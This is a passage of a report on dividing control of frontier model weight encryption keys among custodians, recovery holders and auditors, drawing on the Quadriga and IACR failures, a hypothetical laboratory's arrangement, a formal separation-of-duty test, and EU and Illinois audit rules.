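Lost keys may still explain a small part of the shortfall. Ontario Securities Commission staff did not examine Cotten's encrypted devices, and several other exchanges gave them incomplete records or none. But even if all of the unexplained C$23 million were in wallets that only Cotten could open, it would be about 14% of the shortfall. The Commission considers trading losses, fees and personal spending more likely explanations for that money.

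### One person in every role

At an exchange, different people should credit client accounts, control the wallets, and compare what the exchange owes with what it holds. From 2016 Cotten controlled the first two jobs, and nobody did the third. Early that year he abandoned a plan to list the company on a stock exchange because he found the work cumbersome. His co-founder and the company's chief financial officer, legal counsel and accountants then left, and Cotten remained as the only director and officer. The contractors who kept the site running each saw a small part of it, and one of them described him as the gatekeeper through whom everything had to pass.

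Cotten began trading with invented balances at the exchange's launch in December 2013, more than two years before the accountants left, so having colleagues was not enough by itself to stop him. The exchange needed someone with both the authority and the access to check his entries against real deposits.

That person would have been more useful than a second key holder. The biggest loss began in the exchange's records. When the cheated clients later asked for their money, a second signatory would have approved the payments because they were genuine requests from genuine clients. Someone comparing the C$100 million entry with the bank statements would have found no such payment. Accountants use this form of separation to protect records from the person who profits by changing them, and Clark and Wilson brought it into computer security.

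A laboratory would make the same mistake if it split the wrapping key among five careful custodians but let one engineer edit the list of jobs that may use the key.

A second signatory at Quadriga might have caught the transfers to other exchanges, but only with an independent way to check the destination. Cotten once told a contractor that an address was the exchange's offline storage when it was the deposit address for his own account on another platform. Anyone can look up such an address on the public transaction ledger, but the ledger doesn't usually show who owns it, so a signatory with no other way to check would have had to take Cotten's word.

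The IACR divided control among three keys in a way that let one mistake stop its election. Quadriga didn't divide control, and on the figures used earlier, its single key was less likely to cause a lockout than the IACR's three. If Quadriga's wallets had been full, Cotten's death could still have locked them permanently, so the danger in the popular story is real even though the story is wrong about this case.

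The IACR's failure was also much easier to detect. Its public election page showed that two trustees had submitted their part of the decryption and one had not, so members could confirm the problem. The new vote began within a week of the old one closing. Quadriga's clients could see only the balances on their screens. By November 2016, in the regulator's view, the exchange was almost certain to become insolvent, yet it kept accepting deposits for more than two years.

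## A worked arrangement for one laboratory's weight keys

A laboratory that wants to avoid both the IACR's lockout and Quadriga's one-man control must decide who holds each permission over its keys, and who steps in when those people are away. The large laboratories have not published their answers, so this section uses a hypothetical laboratory with 600 employees. It serves one frontier model from 400 groups of machines, each loading a full copy of the weights. It also stores 10,000 checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved during training. Where it can, the laboratory follows published guidance from NIST, the payment card industry and the cloud companies on who should manage keys, who should use them and how to back them up. Its staffing, response times, delays and drill intervals are assumptions.

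### Accounts and people

The laboratory keeps its keys in one cloud account and its weights in another. AWS describes a centralised approach in which other accounts may use a key but can't manage it, and says this can reduce the risk of accidental deletion and of administrators extending their own powers. Google Cloud has a similar model, in which the security team that manages the keys has no access to the projects that hold the protected data. Google also offers a simpler model for organisations that care more about developers' speed, with keys and data in one project and strict rules about roles. The simpler model would be fine for test data, but one mistaken role in a shared project could undo the separation, so the extra administration of separate accounts seems worth it for frontier weights.

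Google also recommends that a service account, which identifies a program instead of a person, be the only user of a key that protects stored data. The laboratory applies this to both of its main wrapping keys (the serving key for the deployed model and the research key for checkpoints), so no employee can decrypt anything by calling the key service directly.

Five key custodians decide which programs may use the keys. Each holds a physical device that signs approvals, not a piece of the wrapping keys. A small program, the approval service, changes the key policy only after three custodians have signed. Updates to the approval service also need three custodians' signatures, because anyone who could alter it alone could remove the signature requirement.

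The custodians also need different managers. The payment card industry's rules for protecting PINs, reproduced in Securitm's *PIN Security Requirements*, don't let one person directly manage enough custodians to form a key. A manager and their direct reports may not make up a quorum either. With a threshold of three, no manager may have more than two of the five custodians, so the laboratory needs at least three managers. It appoints two people from security, two from finance and one from legal. The finance and legal staff can't judge code, but they can phone the person who made the request and check that the reviewers signed their report.

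| Permission | Who holds it | What else it requires | Nobody may combine it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the encrypted weights | Approved jobs; infrastructure administrators, for maintenance | Nothing | Editing the key policy; holding a backup share |
| Use a wrapping key | Approved jobs, never a person | An automatic check of the job's software | Managing the key |
| Edit the key policy | Custodians | Three of five, then a 24-hour wait | Reading the encrypted weights; administering machines; signing images |
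| Sign a software image | Release reviewers | Two reviewers who did not write the code | Adding images to the approved list |
| Add an image to the approved list | Custodians | Two custodians with different managers | Signing images |
| Administer the machines | Infrastructure administrators | A colleague present for physical work | Managing keys; changing logs |
| Grant permissions in the key account | Nobody, in ordinary use | Emergency access | Every other permission here |
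| Change what the logs record | Security monitoring staff | Two of them; nobody can alter old entries | Any action that the logs record |
| Schedule a key's deletion | Custodians | Three of five and the chief security officer | Deleting the weights or their backups |
| Cancel a key's deletion | Any custodian, or the monitor on duty | Nothing | No restriction |
| Hold a backup share | Five recovery holders outside the security team | Three of five, plus the encrypted backup | Being a custodian; opening the backup safes |

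Developers hold none of these permissions unless they also review releases. They work with the weights only through approved jobs. The protection for old log entries follows RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, which recommends backup storage that nobody can change, especially for logs.

### Combinations that don't show on an organisation chart

The last column of the table shows who openly holds two dangerous permissions. Someone who holds one and can obtain the other is harder to notice.

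| One person can | And could therefore | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Read the encrypted weights and grant permissions in the key account | Give themselves use of the key and decrypt the file | Separate accounts, and a key policy that blocks delegation |
| Read the encrypted weights and edit the key's tags or aliases | Change who may use the key without touching its policy | Treat these edits as policy changes |
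| Read the encrypted weights and reset employees' logins | Sign in as three custodians | Devices that IT staff cannot reissue |
| Re-wrap data keys and control another wrapping key | Move a data key under the key they control | Allow re-wrapping only to a named key |
| Manage three custodians | Pressure them into approving a change | No manager has more than two |
| Hold one backup share now after holding two others before | Rebuild the backup's encryption key alone | A permanent record of who has held which share |

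The cloud administrator in the top row is the most likely problem, because AWS's standard policy lets the account that owns a key grant access to it. AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, gives a modified policy that stops the account from delegating access this way but leaves the account's root (master) login in control of the key. The laboratory uses this version. It also lists each permission by name, because AWS's default grants administrators whole families of commands, including any that AWS adds to them later.

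The rule about old shares also comes from the PIN requirements. As Securitm reproduces it, a custodian in a two-of-three scheme who once held share A may not later receive B or C. Reassigning a share doesn't erase the previous holder's copy or memory of it.

### A researcher needs a checkpoint

On Monday morning a researcher asks to study a checkpoint from last week. The request specifies the checkpoint, the software image that will load it, an end date, and how much output the researcher expects to take away. An access reviewer outside the researcher's reporting line approves the request before lunch.

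No custodian takes part, because the key policy already lets research jobs use the research key if they run an approved image and carry a valid approval for that checkpoint. Once the job has loaded the checkpoint, the researcher sends it instructions and sees the results, within a monthly limit on outgoing data. The approval expires on Friday and the job stops.

If the researcher needs software that isn't on the approved list, two reviewers have to read the code and two custodians have to add the image, which takes about a day. Researchers will complain most about this step, with some justification. Approving flexible analysis tools in advance would make such requests rarer, as it would under the SL5 draft.

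A request for a full copy of the weights outside the research cluster goes to three custodians and the chief security officer. In most cases, they should ask what the researcher wants to do with the copy and find a way to do that inside the cluster.

### A cluster restarts at night

At 3:10 a.m. a power fault restarts 60 of the 400 groups of serving machines. Each group starts the approved image, passes the attestation check and receives the data key. The groups serve the model again as soon as they have loaded the weights, and no staff need to intervene.

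Suppose the laboratory required three of its five custodians to approve each restart. If each is reachable within an hour 90% of the time, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives a quorum 99.1% of the time. That leaves about 75 hours a year when too few custodians could be reached to approve a restart. The 90% figure is too optimistic for the middle of the night. If it falls to 60%, a quorum exists only 68% of the time.

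The approvals would add little security. Suppose each group restarts once a month on average, for a total of about 13 restarts a day. A custodian woken for one of them would see an image hash that the key service had already checked against the approved list, and would approve it. Two custodians would already have made the useful decision when they added the image to the list, on a weekday afternoon with the reviewers' report in front of them.

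With automatic release, an attacker who gets an approved image running on an approved machine also gets the weights into that machine's memory. The laboratory therefore matches every use of the key to a recorded restart and investigates any use without a match. Limiting how often machines may request the key would be less useful, because an attacker needs only one successful request and a limit of 50 an hour would stretch a full restart of all 400 groups to eight hours.

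### A key is rotated

The research key is due for replacement after a year. The laboratory's procedure draws on *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of NIST's main guide to the subject. NIST invited comments on the draft until February 2026 (NIST, 2025).

1. Three custodians approve the rotation. The laboratory's own HSM generates a new wrapping key with no mathematical relation to the old one. Barker and Barker bar US federal systems from deriving a replacement from the old key, since a thief who had the old key and knew the method could calculate the new one.
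2. Staff make a backup of the new key and restore it once in a spare HSM. They do this before the key protects anything, when a faulty backup costs nothing.
3. Staff import the new key into the cloud service. A program then asks the service to unwrap each of the 10,000 data keys with the old key and wrap it again with the new one. The plain data keys never leave the service.
4. An infrastructure administrator compares the number of re-wrapped keys with the inventory, and a test job opens a sample of checkpoints from every storage site.
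5. For 90 days the old key can decrypt but not encrypt. Every use raises an alert, because it probably means that someone missed a file.
6. The custodians disable the old key and later schedule its deletion.

Re-wrapping is quick because the data keys are tiny and the weights themselves don't change. It isn't enough after a leak, because a thief who has the old wrapping key and copies of the old wrapped data keys can still recover the data keys. The laboratory would have to create new data keys and encrypt the weights again. At two terabytes each, the checkpoints total 20 petabytes, which would take about 23 days to encrypt at ten gigabytes per second. Encrypting them again wouldn't protect files the thief had already copied.

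### Four absences

None of these absences stops the model immediately, because serving doesn't depend on people. In most cases, the laboratory therefore has time to recover carefully, which is probably the biggest practical benefit of automatic key release.

| Absence | Deputy | Recovery route | Time limit | Check that keeps duties apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian on leave | One of two standing deputies | Three other custodians activate the deputy | Return date, or 30 days at most | The approval service rejects a deputy who can read weights or administer machines |
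| Three of five unreachable | Both deputies | The two remaining custodians activate them after 24 hours | Seven days | Deputies can't delete keys or appoint custodians |
| Custodian dismissed or coerced | One deputy | Revoke the device, freeze pending changes, review recent approvals | Revoke within 15 minutes; successor within 30 days | Whoever dismisses a custodian can't choose the successor |
| Key service down | A copy of the service in another region | Restore the key from backup into the laboratory's own HSM | Begin after 12 hours; replace the restored key within 30 days | The HSM enforces the same approved list, and those restoring the key can't read the weights |

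When one of the five custodians is on leave, the chance of reaching the three needed for a quorum falls from 99.1% to 94.8%. The laboratory would lack a quorum about six times as often, so a deputy is worth having for any leave longer than a week.

The deputy uses their own device, and the approval service suspends the absent custodian's device. Custodians do not lend their devices, because a colleague with two devices would count as two of the three approvers. The payment card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, also rules out lending. According to WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard, dual control means that no one can use another person's password, PIN or key. The approval service also checks who manages the deputy, since a deputy from finance could become the third custodian reporting to the finance manager.

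Custodians also take leave at the same time. If each one is reachable only 50% of the time in the last week of December, a quorum is available only half the time. The laboratory allows only one custodian at a time to be on leave without a deputy, and it finishes planned policy changes before the holidays.

If three of the five are unreachable, the other two can still add an image to the approved list, provided they have different managers. They can't change the key policy, and in most cases they should wait.

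A security flaw is the main exception. If reviewers find one in an approved image, a single custodian can suspend the image, and two can restore it. To limit sabotage, a single custodian can't suspend the last working image for the deployed model without the chief security officer's agreement. If that image is suspended, machines that restart will stay down until a corrected image is ready.

If a policy change can't wait, the two remaining custodians activate both deputies after 24 hours. All five custodians chose the deputies in advance, so the remaining two can't pick an ally. Any change still needs signatures from three of these four people. Letting the two act alone would be simpler, but an attacker who had recruited two custodians would then only have to wait until the other three were travelling.

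A mistake in the policy could also lock out the approval service itself. The laboratory would then regain access through the key account's root login, which AWS advises customers to use only in an emergency. The legal department keeps the root password in one safe, and the finance department keeps the login device in another. The chief security officer and a board member, neither of whom has access to the weights, must both authorise opening the safes. The session lasts at most four hours, and security staff record it. Meanwhile, the storage account lets only serving machines read the encrypted weights, so someone who misuses the root login to obtain a key has no weights to decrypt with it. Monitoring staff compare the policy before and after the session, and the custodians replace the password the same day.

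The laboratory revokes a custodian's device before telling them they have been dismissed. It doesn't have to replace the wrapping keys, because custodians never see them. If they did, the laboratory would have reason to rotate the keys whenever a custodian left, as the auditing firm KirkpatrickPrice advises in *Events that Drive Key Rotation*. This is a strong argument for giving custodians authority over a key without letting them see it.

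Coercion is harder to detect because a coerced custodian's signature is still valid. One coerced custodian can't make a quorum, and the laboratory also gives each custodian a second PIN that appears to approve a request but silently alerts security. The 24-hour wait on policy changes gives the other custodians time to object, and any one of them can stop a change. If someone coerces three custodians, the only protections left are the wait and the other two custodians.

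Coercion more often comes from a manager who wants something approved by a deadline. The rule about reporting lines helps, but it covers only direct reports, and everyone in a company ultimately answers to its chief executive. An executive who couldn't persuade three custodians might dismiss them and appoint three others. In this laboratory, the remaining custodians nominate a successor and the board confirms the choice. If two custodians leave within 30 days, the board freezes all key deletions until it has asked why they left.

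**If the key service goes down**, running copies keep serving, but a machine that restarts can't load the model. At 13 restarts a day, a laboratory with 10% spare capacity has about three days before customers notice, unless there is also a power cut. The infrastructure administrators first postpone every update that requires a restart.

AWS lets customers replicate certain keys in another region, so the laboratory's machines switch to the copy automatically if the first region fails. If both regions fail for 12 hours, staff call in the recovery holders and rebuild the serving key in an HSM on the laboratory's premises. Barker and Barker advise revoking a recovered key as soon as possible and generating a new one for any further encryption. They permit an organisation to keep decrypting old data with the recovered key, and the serving machines need to do this until staff have re-wrapped the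 data keys.

Saving the plain data key on the serving machines' disks until the service returns would work, but it would also expose the model to every administrator who can read those disks. Barker and Barker warn against this kind of repair when they tell planners to restore access without temporarily losing the protection the controls provide.

### Deleting a key, and losing one

Destroying the only copy of the wrapping key makes every file it protects unreadable at once, including the backups, whereas someone deleting the weights themselves would have to find every copy. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to search. Losing the key by accident has the same effect as deleting it deliberately, except that a deliberate deletion has a waiting period in which it can be cancelled.

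To delete a key deliberately, the laboratory first disables it for 30 days. Anyone with the right permission can re-enable it immediately. If a forgotten job needs the key, the job fails during that month and its owner reports the failure. The custodians then schedule deletion with AWS's longest waiting period, another 30 days. The key is unusable during the waiting period, so a malicious deletion request would prevent restarts at once, even if someone later cancelled it. A deletion request therefore alerts all five custodians and the monitor on duty, any of whom can cancel it alone.

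In AWS, clearing the option that lets administrators delete a key removes their power to schedule a deletion and to cancel one, so the laboratory has to grant cancellation separately. Clearing the option leaves in place the permission to delete key material that a customer has imported. The laboratory imports its keys so that it can keep backups. It reserves this permission for the approval service, because an administrator who held it could disable the model without scheduling a deletion.

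Old keys are usually worth keeping. Barker and Barker call it prudent to retain the keys that decrypt stored data until nobody needs the data. A laboratory might want to compare a new model with a five-year-old checkpoint, and an old wrapping key takes up almost no space. But keeping old keys also keeps dangerous old models readable, so if the laboratory decides to destroy a checkpoint, it should also destroy every copy of that checkpoint's data key.

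The laboratory stores several copies of the wrapped data key, which is easy to overlook. If the small file that holds it were the only copy and became corrupt, the weights would be lost even if the wrapping key were safe. The laboratory also keeps a second copy of the deployed model with another cloud company, encrypted under a reserve key with a separate backup. Keeping second copies of all 10,000 checkpoints this way would be expensive, and most of them aren't worth it.

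### Backup shares and recovery drills

The wrapping keys' backups are encrypted. Five recovery holders each have a share of the decryption key, and any three can rebuild it. The holders are two board members, a lawyer at an outside firm, a university cryptographer and a retired security executive. None works for the security team, because custodians who also held shares could approve a recovery and then carry it out themselves.

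The encrypted backups are in two safes in different cities, and physical security staff control both. Three dishonest holders would still need a backup from a safe and the encrypted weights. Two safes seem a reasonable compromise, since a fire could destroy a single safe, but each extra copy is another target, as Barker and Barker also warn.

Replacing a recovery holder takes more work than replacing a custodian. Old shares still work after the laboratory issues new ones for the same encryption key, so a former holder who kept a copy could combine it with two others from the old set to recover the key. The laboratory therefore has to encrypt the backups under a new key, split that key among the current holders, and destroy the old backups in both cities.

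Twice a year the laboratory rehearses a recovery. Three holders travel to one of the sites and rebuild the real serving key inside a spare HSM. Staff use the key to decrypt a small test file, compare the file's hash with a printed copy, and then wipe the HSM. The test file is encrypted under the same wrapping key as the model, so the drill tests the real backup without decrypting any weights. The second drill includes the two holders who missed the first, so the two drills test every share within a year. A drill needs the same approvals and records as a real recovery because a fake drill would be good cover for a theft.

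Some recoveries fail for ordinary reasons. Barker and Barker's list of problems to plan for includes lost cards, forgotten passwords, broken card readers, missing records of who owns a key, and old hardware or software that is no longer available. A drill would expose most of these. The laboratory also prints the instructions, because staff couldn't read them if the only copy were on the system they were trying to restore.

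Every quarter, the monitoring team phones all five custodians at a random hour and records who answers within an hour. The 90% figure is a guess until the team has these results. If the custodians answer 17 of the year's 20 calls, the estimate falls to 85% and the chance of a quorum to 97.3%, so the laboratory would lack a quorum about three times as often as it had assumed. Twenty calls is a small sample, but a custodian who misses three of four should probably hand the job to someone else.

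This arrangement needs 12 people as custodians, deputies and recovery holders, most of them for a few hours a month. A start-up with 30 employees may not be able to find them, and the PIN requirements make an exception to the reporting-line rule for organisations too small to meet it. Such a company could manage with three custodians and a threshold of two, and let its developers review each other's images. It should still ensure that nobody who can change the key policy can also read the encrypted weights. This separation requires only two people and two cloud accounts, and without it the rest of the arrangement does little to stop a theft.

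## How separation is audited, and what the law now requires

A laboratory may bar anyone who edits its key policy from reading its encrypted weights, but that rule can stop holding over time as people change jobs or someone adds a permission to a backup role. An auditor therefore checks which permissions people actually have and how they have used them. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028, and the European Commission has been able to demand security documents from them since August 2026.

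### What the auditor does

The auditor first turns the written policy into a list of harmful acts, with the permissions each act requires and the minimum number of people it should take. If the only written rule is that authorised staff may use the weights, the auditor has nothing to test and should report that as a finding.

The auditor then extracts the permissions in force from the systems themselves: the cloud accounts' access rules, the key policies, the accounts on serving machines, the emergency logins and the accounts that programs use. A spreadsheet from an administrator isn't enough, because the administrator may be the person with too much access. The auditor also matches every account to a person, since one engineer may have two accounts that each look harmless but together give too much access. Indirect access counts too, because someone who can change a backup program's code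 can use whatever permissions the program has.

The auditor searches that list for people or groups who hold a forbidden combination. It also helps to have a custodian try to open a weights file while the auditor watches, because cloud access rules are complicated and a failed attempt is good evidence that the auditor has read them correctly.

There are usually too many approvals to read them all, so the auditor takes a sample. The auditor should draw it from the log of actions taken, because the file of approved requests omits actions that nobody asked permission for. For each action, the auditor checks that the approver was a different person, held the right role that day and approved the action beforehand.

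If 5% of approvals are faulty, a random sample of 25 has a 28% chance of missing all of them, and a sample of 60 has a 5% chance. Sampling is therefore a decent way to find routine carelessness, but it is very unlikely to catch a single theft. If one of 250,000 approvals in a year is a theft, a sample of 60 has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of including it. The auditor should check every instance of rare and irreversible actions, such as exporting a full copy of the model.

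The auditor also checks emergency access, asking whether there was an emergency, who authorised the access, when it ended, and whether anyone changed a permission without changing it back. The number of emergency logins should match the number of times staff opened the safe that holds the password. An extra login probably means someone has another copy of the password.

### The formal test

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, turn the search for forbidden combinations into a precise test. A policy consists of a set of permissions, p₁ to pₙ, and a number k, the fewest people who should be able to complete the act. The policy holds if no group of fewer than k users together has all the permissions in the set. It is enough to check every group of exactly k − 1 users, because a smaller group can't have more permissions than a larger one that contains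 it:

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}, for all users u₁ to uₖ₋₁

An auditor checks each person individually for a two-person rule, but checks each pair for a three-person rule, because a pair can fail even if every individual passes.

Instead of running this test, many companies assign permissions to roles and forbid anyone to hold two particular roles at once. Suppose a laboratory with four employees wants no one person to be able to both read the encrypted weights and edit the key policy. It gives the first permission to storage administrators and the second to key custodians, and forbids anyone to be both.

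| Person | Assigned roles | Inherited role | Can read encrypted weights | Can edit key policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Storage administrator | None | Yes | No |
| Ben | Key custodian | None | No | Yes |
| Clara | Developer | None | No | No |
| Dan | Key custodian, on-call engineer | Backup operator | Yes | Yes |

All four pass the role check, because nobody is both a storage administrator and a custodian. But Dan fails the formal test with k = 2. As an on-call engineer, he inherits the backup operator's permissions, which include reading the encrypted weights. He can also change the policy to let himself use the key, so he can decrypt the file without anyone's help.

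Li and colleagues' version of the role check counts inherited roles, so it would have caught Dan if he had inherited the storage administrator's role. It doesn't catch him because the exclusion rule doesn't cover backup operators. The laboratory could add a rule that no custodian may be a backup operator. A more durable fix would let backup operators start a backup job without being able to read the files, since another role might later inherit theirs.

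A test of current permissions also misses people who held the two permissions at different times. In Li and colleagues' example, Bob orders goods, loses permission to order, gains permission to authorise payments, and then pays for his own order. At a laboratory, a release reviewer could sign a software image, become a custodian, and approve the same image. An administrator could copy the encrypted weights before changing jobs. The auditor therefore needs a history of permissions and a record of who performed each step.

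Some access systems offer a rule called "dynamic separation of duty", which stops a person from using two roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't enforce separation, because the person can log out, log back in with the other role and finish the task.

### How hard the check is

Li and colleagues proved that the general check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An auditor can prove that a policy fails by naming a group and adding up its permissions, which anyone can quickly confirm, but proving that it holds may require ruling out an enormous number of groups.

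The proof relies on set covering, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a given number of sets can together include every item on a list. If the items are the permissions the act requires and each set is one person's permissions, the problem is to decide whether that many people can together complete the act.

The difficulty depends mostly on k. At a company with 600 employees, a two-person rule takes 600 checks, a three-person rule takes 179,700, and a five-person rule takes about 5.3 billion. The auditor can reduce these numbers by treating people with identical permissions as one, because a second such person adds nothing to a group. If the 600 employees have 40 different sets of permissions, the five-person rule takes 91,390 checks.

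Checking whether people obey the role rules is fast at any size. Showing that the rules will keep duties separate whatever roles people receive later is much harder. Li and colleagues proved that this second problem is coNP-complete even for the simplest two-person policies and rules about pairs of roles, although existing software often solves such problems well in practice.

Newer access systems have a similar difficulty. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied a model called next-generation access control. They found that its safety problem, broadly whether someone can end up with a permission they shouldn't have, is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, but real-world rules about mutually exclusive attributes brought it close to its worst case.

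A laboratory should still be able to run the formal test, because most rules about weights require only two or three people. A computer can repeat the test before every change to permissions and block any change that fails, which would have caught Dan before he received his second role.

### A control that worked all year

A well-designed control can still fail for part of the year. Suppose a laboratory's system requires two approvals for every export. In March, an engineer turns the requirement off during an outage and forgets to turn it back on for three weeks. An auditor who looks at the settings in December will find nothing wrong, and one who checks them on 25 random days during the year will still miss the gap about one time in five. A complete history of changes to the setting would reveal the gap, as would a formal test that runs every day and stores its results.

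The history is useful only if recording continued throughout. During the lapse in filtering at Anthropic's vendors, recording was also off, so an auditor sampling the flags then would have found none to question.

Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls operated effectively over a period, typically three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

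However, the company chooses which systems the report covers and writes its own controls to meet general criteria. A laboratory could get a clean Type 2 report on the service its customers use while leaving out the cluster where researchers handle the weights. The report can also exclude controls that a cloud provider runs, which is a serious gap if the provider's staff administer the machines.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that an outside body found an organised system for assessing risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. It normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The standard lists segregation of duties as a control, but a company can leave it out with a justification. The certificate doesn't list the permissions the auditor examined or the exceptions found.

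Anthropic holds both, and they are reasonable evidence that its security department is orderly. But an outsider can't tell from them whether one person could decrypt its weights. A Type 2 report would be much better evidence if its scope included the weights and the key service, and if one of the listed controls specified the exact combination of access rights that no one person may hold.

### The EU's code of practice

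The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission says that signing it gives developers more legal certainty than proving compliance by other methods. Its security section, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to a model's weights (called "parameters" in the code) until the developer publishes or securely deletes them.

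Signatories must set a security goal that covers insider threats, which the code defines as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. The code's examples of insiders include senior managers and members of the research team. Covering them is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which leaves out employees who have or can request access to systems that process weights. The code doesn't specify how strong the protection against insiders must be, so Anthropic could argue that its existing controls are enough. But a security goal that left these employees out altogether would not seem to comply. Because the definition includes AI systems, a signatory would also do well to include its agents' accounts in the formal test.

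Signatories commit to controlling access by "explicitly authorising only required software and persons" and to checking those authorisations at least every six months. They also keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt stored copies, and limit how many people can use the weights without a protective interface. They carry out background checks on people who can reach the weights or "systems that manage the access to such parameters", which would include most key custodians. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice.

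The code's security measures do not mention separation of duties, dual control or a second approver. Its rules on management come closest. One way to meet them includes appointing an executive to monitor risk who "must not also be responsible" for activities such as research and product development. That separates duties at the top of the company but would not stop one engineer from holding both of Dan's permissions.

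The code requires outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the signatory presumably decides whether it is. The code also lists "periodic personnel integrity testing" as a way to validate defences against insiders, but doesn't explain what the tests involve.

### What the Commission has asked for

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can require documents from a developer and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. A developer with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

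The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on the 26th. One set covered safety and security, including protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. The human risks presumably include insiders. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients, but cash.ch reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests.

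It is not clear whether they had to answer. The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", and Mondaq explains that, under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it sends a misleading reply. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had said that answering requests would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

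The AI Office has few people to read the answers. About 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety before the powers took effect, while the chairs who led the drafting of the code's security chapter had wanted 100 in its safety unit. The office could save staff time by asking each developer for two dated lists exported from the live systems, one of everyone who can read the encrypted weights and one of everyone who can change the policy on the weights' encryption key. Staff could check the lists for overlaps in an hour.

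### Illinois and California

Illinois went further than other US states by requiring outside audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act's main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

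That covers copying and altering the weights, but not making them unusable. The provisions on frameworks and audits don't mention separation of duties, but they do require a company to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. This gives an auditor a reason to ask about AC-5, NIST's control on separation of duties.

Each company must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The audit report must include "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls". The law forbids the audit if either side "has a financial interest in the other party", and the fee may not depend on the result. These are sensible minimum rules, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. As in financial auditing, an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

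The auditor tests the company's compliance with the law and with the company's own framework. If the framework requires two people from different departments to approve every export, the auditor can check whether they did, but a requirement for "strong access controls" gives the auditor much less to check. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Illinois could counter this by setting a few minimum controls, including a rule that no one person can both read the encrypted weights and change the key policy.

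Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53. But SB 53 doesn't require annual independent audits or separation of duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts SB 53's reliance on developers' own assessments with independent verification in Illinois. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Such a register could help a laboratory find a suitable auditor, but it would not determine how the laboratory divides control of its weights.

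| | EU code of practice | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | People, AI models and AI systems with access to sensitive resources | "Internal" parties, not defined |
| Separation of duties for weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Outside check of security | If internal expertise is inadequate | Every year from 2028 |
| Independence | "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" | No financial interest in either direction; fee independent of the result |
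| Report of stolen weights | Within five days | Within 72 hours, but a theft of weights alone counts only if it causes death or injury |

The last row shows a weakness in the Illinois law. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer might not have to report it until somebody got hurt, when it would be too late to recover the weights.

### Who audits the auditor's access

An auditor who finds out who can decrypt the weights also learns whom a thief would want to bribe. The audit's working papers are therefore nearly as sensitive as the permissions they describe, and the auditor needs limits too.

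Lists of permissions, settings and logs are enough for the audit, so the auditor doesn't need the weights or the keys. The laboratory can provide a read-only account that expires when the audit ends, and include it in the formal test like any other account. Security monitoring staff would normally review what the account does, but the audit covers their work too, so a copy of the account's log should also go to someone outside the security department, such as the board's audit committee.

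The Illinois law allows a company to require that the auditor work on its premises, and to restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. The company must also give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law, along with any other material the audit reasonably needs. It could still use the restrictions to make the audit slow and hard to verify. Auditors normally have to keep evidence for their conclusions, and an auditor who leaves without any records can't later show what the company provided. One solution is for the company to keep the evidence in a sealed archive on its premises and let the auditor take away the archive's hash, so that any later change could be detected.

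### Does publication help attackers?

Laboratories have a good reason to keep some details secret, since criminals could use a published list of custodians to choose whom to threaten and a list of exceptions to decide where to attack first. Both legal regimes allow for this. Signatories of the EU code may remove sensitive details from the summaries they publish, but must give the AI Office an unredacted report unless national security law prevents it. Illinois lets companies redact material to protect their cybersecurity, even in the copy of the audit report that goes to the state, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. The auditor in Illinois may therefore be the only outsider who sees everything, which leaves fewer copies to steal but no other outsider who could notice something the auditor missed.

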